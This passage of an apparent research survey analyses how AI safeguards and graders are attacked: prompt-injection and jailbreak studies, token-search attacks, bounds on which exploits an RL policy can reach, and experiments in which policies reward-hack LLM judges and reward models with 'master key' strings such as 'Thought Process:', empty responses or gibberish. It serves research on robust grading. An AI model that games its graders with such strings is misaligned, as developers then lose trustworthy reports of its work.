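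Prompts devised by people need not look ordinary either. The follow-up paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the older system. Attackers scattered fragments of a request through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or had the model answer in metaphors and code words that meant nothing without the prompt. A reader would notice at once that something was odd. The disguises can also make the model less capable, as when two attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent.

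The newer classifiers read the prompt and the reply together, which makes code words easier to spot. The rate of serious breaches fell from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000, though with so few breaches the size of the improvement is uncertain. The final system, which also uses the guarded model's internal activity, flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic. No participant found, in 1,700 hours, a method that worked fully on all the target questions.

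Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attempts at prompt injection, the attack through hidden instructions that Google had tested on Gemini. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The automated attempts came from a language model that proposed injections and revised them based on the target's responses. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, against models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, at least one person succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

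That comparison favors the human participants, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario that the search attempted only once. On some challenges, fewer than one submission in a hundred succeeded. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. A good language-model attacker was therefore about as strong as a dedicated individual, at least in this simulated office.

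Many of the successful injections on both sides read like ordinary office messages, presenting the malicious step as company policy or as a formality that had to be completed first. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag such messages without also flagging many honest ones, since organisations do send messages like these. They tested four detectors protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the automated search succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth. These attacks come closest to having all three properties from the start of this section.

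Google's work on Gemini shows how differently training affects attacks that use random strings and attacks written in prose. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful injections, then ran new attacks against it and compared the success rates with those for Gemini 2.0.

| Attack | Kind of text | Email task, 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar task, 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | ends in random tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |
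| Actor Critic | ordinary English | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| TAP | ordinary English | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |

The training data covered the email tool but not the calendar. Resistance to random strings carried over completely to the calendar, but resistance to TAP hardly carried over at all. One likely reason is that legitimate emails almost never contain strings of unrelated tokens, so a model can learn to disregard them without losing much usefulness, whereas it has to keep reading and often obeying ordinary English. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability also made the prose attacks more effective. They tested the model without the safeguards used in Google's products.

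### Why token search still wins on open models

These results seem to conflict with those of Boreiko and colleagues, who tested ten open chatbots and found that token searches beat language-model attackers, even with a perplexity filter. The split between open and commercial models doesn't fully explain the difference, because beam search also did well against Gemini 2.0, where Google's researchers could guide it using the model's probabilities.

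Outside attackers usually see only the model's reply or refusal. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and tried one on only one of the twelve defences they studied. It succeeded in 96 per cent of cases, while their trained attacker, which writes prose, succeeded in 98 per cent against the same defence. The choice of method may therefore hardly matter when the attacker has full access and the defence is weak.

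A token search also has a different goal from an attacker who wants a full answer, because it only optimizes for a compliant opening. Thompson and Sklar found that well-trained models can begin with the compliant words and then refuse, even when the search has driven its loss almost to zero. The loss is an even poorer measure of success in a bounty that demands detailed answers to ten questions.

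Human rewording and token search also overlap more than the comparison suggests, since the random search of Boreiko and colleagues relied on a hand-written template. Attacks on Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, an intermediate version of the newer system, may also have combined the two. Participants in the bounty found no method that worked fully on every question. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools, but don't specify whether the tools rewrote sentences or searched for tokens.

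## Which outputs a policy can reach

Unlike the outside attackers in the previous sections, a policy can submit only what it generates. A norm ball limits inputs by their distance from a starting input. The corresponding limit for a policy is an output's probability under the starting policy, meaning the model before anyone used the grader to select its outputs or train it.

Let π₀ be the starting policy and let q be the probability that it answers a prompt x with an exploit:

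q(x) = the sum of π₀(y | x) over every response y that the grader scores well although it fails the task.

The smallest q at which a policy can still reach the exploits depends on how the output is produced. A single sample reaches only exploits that the policy already writes fairly often. Best-of-N reaches rarer ones, and RL against the grader can reach rarer ones still. A policy that can run code may also search for an exploit and copy the result into its output.

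### Drawing more samples

The chance that N independent samples include at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≤ Nq.

The right-hand side adds up the chances that each sample is an exploit. It counts sets of samples with several exploits more than once, so it is never too low, and it is accurate when Nq is small. If q is one in a million, a thousand samples have about a one in a thousand chance of containing an exploit. Best-of-N can return an exploit only if it has drawn one, so its chance of returning one has the same upper bound.

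The policy here includes the sampling settings. Many services discard the least likely tokens before each draw, so q is zero for any string that requires a discarded token.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeated sampling raises the chance of a harmful answer. Harmful answers behave like exploits in this respect. They gave five open chatbots 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6 per cent of the requests drew a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74 per cent drew at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

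A trained judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of the requests even if the chatbot never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's result of 17.9 per cent suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, because random errors at a rate of two in 100,000 would be enough to produce that result.

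Best-of-N moves the policy a surprisingly short way in KL divergence. Rank all outputs by the grader's score, and let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that rank below a given one. If every output is very rare, a single draw is about equally likely to land at any u between 0 and 1, and the best of N draws lands there with a density close to N·uᴺ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best draws gives the right-hand side of

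KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This is only an upper limit, because a language model's outputs are discrete and some may have substantial probability. For example, with two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), however large N is. The limit is close to the true value when no two outputs tie and each is much rarer than 1/N. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples therefore moves the output distribution at most 5.9 nats (units of the natural logarithm) from the starting policy. Yet if q is 10⁻³ and the grader scores exploits above everything else, 63 per cent of the selected outputs will be exploits.

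### The cost in KL divergence

RL changes the policy's probabilities directly, so no fixed N limits it. It is still possible to calculate the smallest KL divergence that can raise the share of exploits from q to p. The cheapest change multiplies the probability of every exploit by p/q and that of every other output by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Anything less even adds to the divergence. The minimum is therefore

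KL ≥ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A text of n tokens with perplexity P has probability P⁻ⁿ, so we can easily compare the probability of a typical token-search string with that of a short, ordinary-looking one.

| Exploit | Probability | Samples for an even chance of drawing it | Least KL divergence to make it half of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens at perplexity 10 | 10⁻³ | 693 | 2.8 nats |
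| Twenty tokens at perplexity 10⁶ | 10⁻¹²⁰ | about 7 × 10¹¹⁹ | 137 nats |

A developer who draws a few hundred samples per prompt has a good chance of finding the short exploit, but no amount of sampling will produce the long one.

The probability of an output depends on its length as much as its perplexity. Twenty tokens at perplexity 10 have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which is lower than the 10⁻¹⁸ of three tokens at perplexity 10⁶. A policy is therefore about as unlikely to produce a particular fluent passage as a particular short string of nonsense. Fluent exploits are easier to reach mainly because a fluent text usually has many variants that would work equally well.

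A KL penalty limits which outputs a policy can reach, and how strict the limit is depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The optimal policy then multiplies the probability of each output by e^(R/β), where R is the output's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives this solution, though it uses the trade-off for another purpose.

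If exploits earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the best possible policy at a β of 0.05 multiplies the starting odds of an exploit by e²⁰, or about 500 million. This raises a probability of 10⁻³ to near certainty, but a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰, like that of the twenty-token gibberish, only rises to about 10⁻¹¹¹. At a β of 0.001, the factor is about 10⁴³⁴, and the best possible policy would write almost nothing but the gibberish. A weak penalty therefore rules out very little in principle, even if training would never find that policy. If honest answers also earned 1, the best possible policy would keep the starting policy's ratio of exploits to honest answers, so exploits are most dangerous on prompts where the policy rarely succeeds honestly.

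### One string or a whole set

The 10⁻¹²⁰ in the table is the probability of a single string, whereas q is the total probability of all the exploits for a prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of twenty tokens. If 10²⁰ of them worked and each had a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰, q would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and making exploits half of all outputs would take 114 nats instead of 137. Even if every twenty-token string with a perplexity of 10⁶ or more worked, their total probability could not exceed 10¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻¹²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. Making them half of all outputs would then take at least 22 nats, and single samples or best-of-N would still never produce an exploit.

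This argument works only because the perplexity is higher than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A twenty-token string with a perplexity of 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, but there are enough possible strings that 10⁷⁷ of them could work. Together they would have a probability of 10⁻³, as high as that of the three-token exploit. The number of working strings for a real grader is unknown, so the perplexity of one known exploit gives only a lower limit on q.

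The same problem arises with ordinary language. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) often measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence with instructions for making a dangerous substance. This probability can be computed in a single run of the model, but as they point out, it excludes the same instructions in any other wording. They also drew hundreds of samples and counted those that contained a key term, a broader measure that takes much more compute.

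q also depends heavily on the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the chatbot, and the rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2 in 10,000 to 45 per cent. A policy in training sees thousands of prompts, and the chance that one sample from each includes an exploit is at most the sum of their separate values of q. A few prompts with a high q can therefore account for most of the risk, and an average over a small test set may miss them.

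### What training can find

Without a KL penalty, the training objective doesn't penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, so the 137 nats only measure how far it would have to move. Exploration limits which outputs it can reach instead, because RL reinforces only outputs that the policy has sampled.

If q stays constant over a run of 1,000 updates with 512 responses each, the batch size Zhang and colleagues used, an exploit with a probability of 10⁻³ appears about once every two updates. An exploit with a probability of 10⁻⁶ has a 40 per cent chance of appearing during the run. A single appearance may raise its probability too little for the policy to draw it again. At a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the chance that the exploit appears at all is about 5 in 10¹⁵.

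But q changes during training. Suppose that a reward model adds a little to the score for each of ten oddities of style, and that each occurs independently in one response in a hundred. The starting policy would write a response with all ten about once in 10²⁰ attempts. But each batch of 512 responses contains about five with any given oddity, and these score slightly higher than the rest. Training can therefore make every oddity nearly universal, so that almost every response contains all ten. The policy has then moved 46 nats without needing to sample anything rarer than one in a hundred.

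As in token search, partial progress has to earn a partial reward. A reward model with a continuous score provides that, and a judge that answers only YES or NO can also provide it across many questions. An opening phrase that fools the judge on 5 per cent of questions gets some reinforcement, and a variant that fools it on 10 per cent gets more. If an exploit scores no better than an ordinary wrong answer until its last token is in place, there are no partial rewards to lead the policy to it.

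Updates also affect outputs that the policy never sampled, because all outputs depend on the same parameters. For example, reinforcing one empty opening probably makes similar ones more likely. Exploration therefore limits the policy less than the calculation with a fixed q suggests, and no formula gives the limit in advance.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, argue that a real policy in RL would never sample the strings that gradient-based attacks produce, whose perplexity they put at 10⁶ to 10⁸. They looked instead for exploits among the judge's own likely continuations, and some policies in their RL runs found exploits without being given any. Their claim about gradient-based strings is safe for a single sample or best-of-N if the strings are long and have similar perplexity under the policy. For RL it is plausible but unproven, because perplexity under one fixed model doesn't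 show what a policy may write after thousands of updates. Zhang and colleagues did obtain gibberish through RL, but that doesn't refute the claim, because their scrambled vocabulary meant the policy didn't have to move from normal text to gibberish.

### Searching with a program

A policy that can run code can also reach improbable strings by writing a program that runs a token search against the grader, then reading the result and copying it into its answer. Once the string is in the context, each token has a high probability when the policy copies it, however strange the string looks.

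The limits above still hold, but q must now cover everything the policy does on the way to its answer. Suppose the policy starts such a search once in a thousand attempts, half of the searches succeed, and it then submits the string nine times in ten. The probability of an exploit is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 1 in 2,200, even if the string has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰ without the search. RL can then reinforce searching like any other behavior. Measuring the perplexity of the final string without its context would wrongly suggest that the policy has almost no chance of producing the exploit.

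To succeed, the policy needs enough computation, the skill to run the attack, and access to the grader or a similar model. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the skill by giving AI agents the papers and code for 75 defences of image classifiers and asking them to write programs that produce adversarial images. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 per cent of the 24 defences from a self-study course, where the code is short and clear, but only 13 per cent of the 51 from real research code. The agent that did best on the research code broke 21 per cent of those defences and 54 per cent of the course versions.

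These results date from March 2025, and models have since become far better programmers. In the *Claudini* comparison of 2026, an AI agent designed token searches that beat all 33 published methods. We can therefore no longer assume that a leading model lacks the skill to attack a grader this way, but it may still lack the access. A policy that sees only its own prompt has neither the grader's gradients nor its probabilities, and a string computed on a substitute model may not work on the grader. Researchers asked for the attack in both studies, so the results don't show how often a policy would attempt one unasked.

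### Quantilizers

Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the starting policy. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a general rule for AI systems based on a similar limit. It ranks the outputs of a starting distribution by score and draws at random from the top fraction f of the probability mass. No output becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before, so if the chance of an exploit was q under the starting distribution, it is now at most q/f.

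With f = 0.01, exploits with a total probability q of 10⁻⁶ can make up at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's outputs. If q is 10⁻³, they can make up at most 10 per cent, and they reach that share if they all score in the top hundredth. If q is 0.01 or more, all the quantilizer's outputs may be exploits.

This protection differs from a limit on KL divergence, which restricts only the average of a logarithm. In the table above, a KL divergence of 2.8 nats was enough to raise exploits from 0.1 to 50 per cent of outputs, a factor of 500. A quantilizer's KL divergence is ln(1/f), so one with the same divergence has an f of about 0.063. It can't make any output more than 16 times as likely, which keeps exploits below 1.6 per cent.

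The starting distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, the expected cost of drawing from the top tenth is at most ten times that of following the starting distribution. Quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep to such a cost limit. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer.

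Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Carey divides what the designer wants into the explicit score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. The starting distribution must do acceptably on the hidden part on average, and the hidden part must have an upper bound. Without that bound, a few extremely good actions could offset terrible ones in the average. The quantilizer might then pick the terrible ones, and only plain imitation of the starting distribution keeps a guarantee.

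Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, with human play as the starting distribution. In all three, RL agents that maximised a flawed score did well on the score but badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better at the real task. Drawing from the top hundredth was much better than imitating the human players at making a simulated leg hop forwards. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

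According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the increases in probability multiply across steps. A system that drew from the top tenth at each of twenty tokens could make a string 10²⁰ times as likely as before. Ranking complete responses avoids this for a single answer, but an agent that takes many actions still has the problem. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and shows how to compute the resulting policy efficiently, though it assumes that costs are independent in a certain sense.

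### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

To apply any of these limits, a developer needs an estimate of q, but plain sampling can't provide one when q is small. If 10,000 samples contain no exploit, q could be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹²⁰. A million samples would contain ten exploits on average in the first case and almost certainly none in the second.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to get more information from each sample. They altered a chatbot's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, drew k answers from this altered model g, and computed

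estimate of q = (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · π₀(yᵢ) / g(yᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If the altered model writes a certain answer with probability 0.01 and the original writes it with probability 10⁻⁶, each occurrence counts as 10⁻⁴. On average this gives the correct value, and it matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴.

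The method could also estimate how often a model exploits a grader, if the developer had an independent way to recognise exploits, such as a stricter check of the mathematics. But the altered model has to write the same kinds of exploit as the original. If it hardly ever writes one kind, a realistic number of samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The smallest published estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request, are also far too small for the team to check with 10,000 ordinary samples.

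Wu and Hilton studied a different probability, in which the inputs are random and the model's output for each input is fixed. They asked how often a small language model would choose a particular token when its input came from a known distribution. If the inputs were a policy's responses, the model were a judge, and the outcome being measured were a YES for a wrong answer, this probability would be q. Their experiments were much simpler, with independent input tokens and models of one, two or four layers.

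They measured the true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model on about 4 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Two methods searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. One of these used an adapted version of GCG. Other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores and extrapolated to the rare event without finding an example. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and searching worked better than extrapolating.

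Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Similarly, a developer's failure to find exploits after a hard search is compatible with many values of q.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the searches often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which raised the zeros, but a developer who doesn't know the true probabilities can't do this. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It finds the internal states that come closest to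 producing the token, generates more states like them, and repeats. Ten steps that each keep one state in ten would give an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. On the same small models, their method was usually more accurate than the best extrapolation method of 2024 when errors in both directions counted equally. The older method tends to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates counted as much worse, which may be the right weighting for a catastrophic failure.

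Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures instead of estimating each one. They measured the probability of a bad output for each of a few hundred prompts, took the ten highest values, and extrapolated to the highest value in a much larger set. Under their rule, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, the negative logarithm has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ among 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴ among 100,000. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

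They contrast this with optimising for failures, which can find cases too rare to occur in use and miss cases that will. But their forecasts assume that the prompts and the model stay as they were during the test. RL against a grader changes the model after every batch, so a forecast made before training covers the starting policy and best-of-N. A developer would have to repeat the measurement during training.

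## Text exploits that policies find in reward models and judges

The limits on what a policy can reach don't determine which exploits it will find. The best evidence on that comes from training runs. In some runs, developers were trying to improve the policy, but it learned exploits instead. In others, researchers trained a policy as an attacker and gave it help it would not have in an ordinary run.

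### Openings without an answer

Zhao and colleagues discovered their exploits by accident while using RL to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each response against a reference answer. In one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. When the team gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, its whole response was "Thought Process:" for 94 per cent of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." for another 3 per cent. The judge marked about 90 per cent of such responses correct.

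The team also names "Solution" among the phrases the policy ended up producing, but it isn't among the thirteen responses they list, which cover 99 per cent of the outputs. Their evidence for that word comes from submitting it to judges themselves.

An honest response earns a YES only if it is right, so an opener that earns a YES 90% of the time scores higher than any honest policy that is right less often. The run's KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.01. If a YES earns a reward of 1, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of an accepted response by about 10⁴³. The run normalised its rewards, so the exact factor would differ, but a penalty this weak could hardly rule out a two-word heading.

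Zhao and colleagues then put together ten "master keys": a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the three English openers above, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the entire answer to questions from five benchmarks, so any YES was a false positive.

| Judge | Average over all keys and benchmarks | Benchmark with the lowest average | Benchmark with the highest average | Worst single key |
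|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 66.2% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 51.4% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 3.6% | 21.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 3.9% | 22.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 0.7% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.6% | 37.3% |

The strongest models rarely failed on some benchmarks but often failed on others. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the keys on questions from many subjects, yet it accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7 per cent of the high-school problems in MATH. The model o1 did worst on the primary-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

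Phrases close in meaning to the English keys also worked. A search of 1.5 million short texts for such phrases turned up "Let's do this step by step." It fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K questions.

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions had low false-positive rates and good judgement, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate from 87.6 per cent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 per cent on MATH, which fits this explanation. On open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority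 of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average to 50.9 per cent but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent.

The team's main remedy was to train a judge to resist master keys. They started with 160,000 graded responses from earlier work and added 20,000 truncated ones. To make these, they had GPT-4o-mini solve questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted master keys 0.1 per cent of the time on average and 2.9 per cent at worst. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

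The truncated answers explain only part of the result. A judge of the same size, trained only on the original 160,000 responses, already averaged 1.1 per cent, though its worst case was 11.5 per cent. The test also used a fixed list of strings, which is easier to withstand than a policy that keeps adapting to the judge.

### Strings a model is likely to write

Li and colleagues replaced the hand-picked list with a search. They doubt that a policy would sample strings made with gradients, so they took their candidates from a model's likely outputs. For each of 50 questions per dataset, the model receives the question and a cue that a solution follows. The search keeps the 300 most likely first tokens, then the 200 most likely two-token continuations, and narrows step by step to five continuations of seven tokens. Each candidate then goes to the judge in place of an answer, and those that turn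 a NO into a YES join the pool.

The resulting strings had perplexities between 1 and 100, compared with 10⁶ to 10⁸ for the team's GCG strings. The comparison uses only the most natural string of each type for each question, so it is less decisive than it looks. A policy would hardly ever sample the GCG strings, but the same is true of a seven-token string at perplexity 100, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁴. A policy could easily sample shorter strings, or ones near the bottom of the perplexity range.

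Li and colleagues tested the strings in two ways that need no training. In the replacement test, the string is the entire answer. In 22 of the 24 judge-dataset pairs (six judges, four datasets), at least one string in the pool worked on more than 90 per cent of the questions. The ten master keys did about as well on GSM8K, averaging 96.5 per cent across the six judges, but averaged only 54 to 72 per cent on the other three datasets.

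Much of that gap comes from the size of the pools. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, 936 strings together fooled the judge on 99.9 per cent of questions, but the ten most widely effective ones reached 61.5 per cent and the best single string 32.7 per cent. The ten hand-picked master keys reached 68 per cent on the same judge and dataset, so with ten strings each, the search did no better there than hand-picking.

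In the append test, the judge grades a wrong answer with one string added at the end, which is closer to what a policy might submit. Omni-Judge, a Llama-based model trained to grade mathematics, accepted the wrong answer with at least one of the strings on 58.1 per cent of questions, and Llama-3.2-3B did so on 27.5 per cent. The general-purpose Qwen and Gemma judges did so on at most 23 per cent. The hardened judge from Zhao and colleagues accepted none, although some of the same strings had worked on it for 2 to 10 per cent of questions in the replacement test.

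The judges fail for different reasons. Many strings that fool Omni-Judge imitate the hidden markers that separate turns in a chat. When the team discarded every string containing such a marker, a role name, an answer heading or a verdict word, Omni-Judge's replacement rate on a separate pool fell from 30.4 to 1.4 per cent. The rate for Qwen3-30B fell only from 98.3 to 94.5 per cent, because ordinary text also fools it. The word "Okay," alone made Qwen3-30B accept between 50 and 87 per cent of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. No filter can remove such words without damaging honest responses.

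### Training with no attack supplied

Neither test shows what a policy would do by itself, so Li and colleagues trained a very small one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using GRPO with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They gave the policy none of the strings. Each run had 500 steps of 16 responses, or 8,000 responses, and the team called a run collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of them. Five of 10 runs collapsed on MATH, and 3 of 10 collapsed on GSM8K.

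Across the 20 runs, the policy produced 13,190 false positives, of which 88 per cent were empty responses. The search could not have found this exploit, because its candidates had between one and seven tokens. Only a few hundred outputs resembled strings from the pool, such as repeated role headings or the sentence "You are a helpful assistant".

In one run, the policy wrote coherent mathematics for 150 steps, and then its responses became shorter. At step 167 it answered a question about divisors by repeating the programming term "AuthProvider" more than thirty times, and the judge output YES. By step 170 its responses were empty. Training may drift towards short outputs even without a reward for them, since two of the ten MATH runs with a hardened judge also ended with very short responses. If the judge accepts empty responses, the policy then keeps producing them.

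A judge that makes random mistakes does a different kind of damage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable graders, lists experiments in which researchers flipped rewards at random. This weakened the policies, by 0.2 to 30.7 points in one set of experiments. Random errors favour no particular response, so the policy has none to converge on, but it can learn to give empty responses if the judge consistently errs in their favour.

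To harden Qwen3-30B, the team fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers. The other half mixed bare strings from the pool, ordinary wrong answers, and strings placed inside a solution. The training strings came from Qwen models, and the test strings from Llama and Gemma models. The share of questions on which at least one test string worked fell from 98.3 to 0.4 per cent. None of the 20 new RL runs collapsed. The number of wrongly accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74, even though the pool contained none.

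A fresh search on two other models produced 3,954 new strings, and at least one of them still fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B on 10.3 per cent of questions. For Omni-Judge, drawing training strings equally from nine kinds cut the rate on unfamiliar strings to 10 per cent, whereas sampling the pool at random left it at about 32 per cent, no better than before.

Two further judges show how poorly the replacement test can predict what happens in training.

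| Judge | MATH questions with a successful string, replacement test | RL runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | none |
| general-verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The small policy didn't exploit Omni-Judge because it never wrote the chat markers that fool that judge. The general-verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied one in its reasoning and then approved the response. In each run, it wrongly accepted about half of the 8,000 responses.

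The zero for this verifier is doubtful. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space on 66.8 per cent of MATH questions, while Li and colleagues measured almost no false positives with the same ten master keys. The results may differ because Li and colleagues generally read the verdict from the judge's first token, which would not work for a model that reasons before giving its verdict.

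A stronger policy relied less on the judge's mistakes. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and the unhardened judge, three runs on MATH produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for a collapse. About 85 per cent of the accepted answers were correct. Li and colleagues describe the false positives as remaining reward hacking, but the totals don't show whether training made them more common, and some would occur with any imperfect judge.

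### Pleasing one reward model and displeasing another

A policy trained against a reward model usually improves its answers while it drifts towards exploits, which makes pure exploits hard to isolate. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, dealt with this by bringing in a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to

maximise R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x),

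where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the other one, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T(x) is the average R₁ score of the starting policy's responses to the prompt x. A response below this threshold receives a heavy penalty.

The team set λ between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 3 on the target and 2 on the other model gets a reward of 3 − 20 = −17, while a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the other gets 1 + 20 = 21. The policy therefore gains most by lowering the second model's score as far as possible while staying just above average on the target. Two reward models rarely give a good response such different scores, so the method tends to find bad responses.

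The policy started as Llama-3.1-8B and attacked three leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the policy's response higher than an ordinary one, but the evaluators preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, the team also ran normal RL against the same reward models for three times the training length that gave the best results.

| Reward model under attack | Longer normal training, human evaluators | Adv-RM, human evaluators | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as evaluator | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as evaluator |
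|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human evaluation used about 50 samples per method. Bukharin and colleagues think the model evaluators may underestimate the attacks' success rate because the attacks can fool them too. That might explain why the rate was 24 per cent with Llama 405B as the evaluator and 83 per cent with human evaluators.

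The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one gave them to text without punctuation. In a simulated setting, longer normal training mostly led to good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, so finding most of these exploits required the second reward model to guide the search.

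To harden the reward model, Adv-RM paired about 1,000 of its attacks with better-than-average ordinary responses, labelled the ordinary ones as preferred, and trained a new reward model from scratch with these pairs added. After a second round, the attack no longer worked. That result covers only the Adv-RM attack, which can't find a response that both reward models overrate.

Training new policies against the hardened model is a more useful test. Bukharin and colleagues did this with their own 8-billion-parameter reward models and evaluated the policies with other models. With hardening, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the simulated setting, the best score a policy reached rose only slightly, so the main gain was that training stayed useful for longer. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the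 policies worse, which the team attributes to the attacks being too similar. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

### Gibberish through a scrambled vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues' TOMPA attack, described in the first section, goes furthest from ordinary text. A fixed mapping scrambles the policy's tokens before the reward model scores them. One version uses a random permutation of the vocabulary, and the other interprets the policy's token numbers with a different model's vocabulary.

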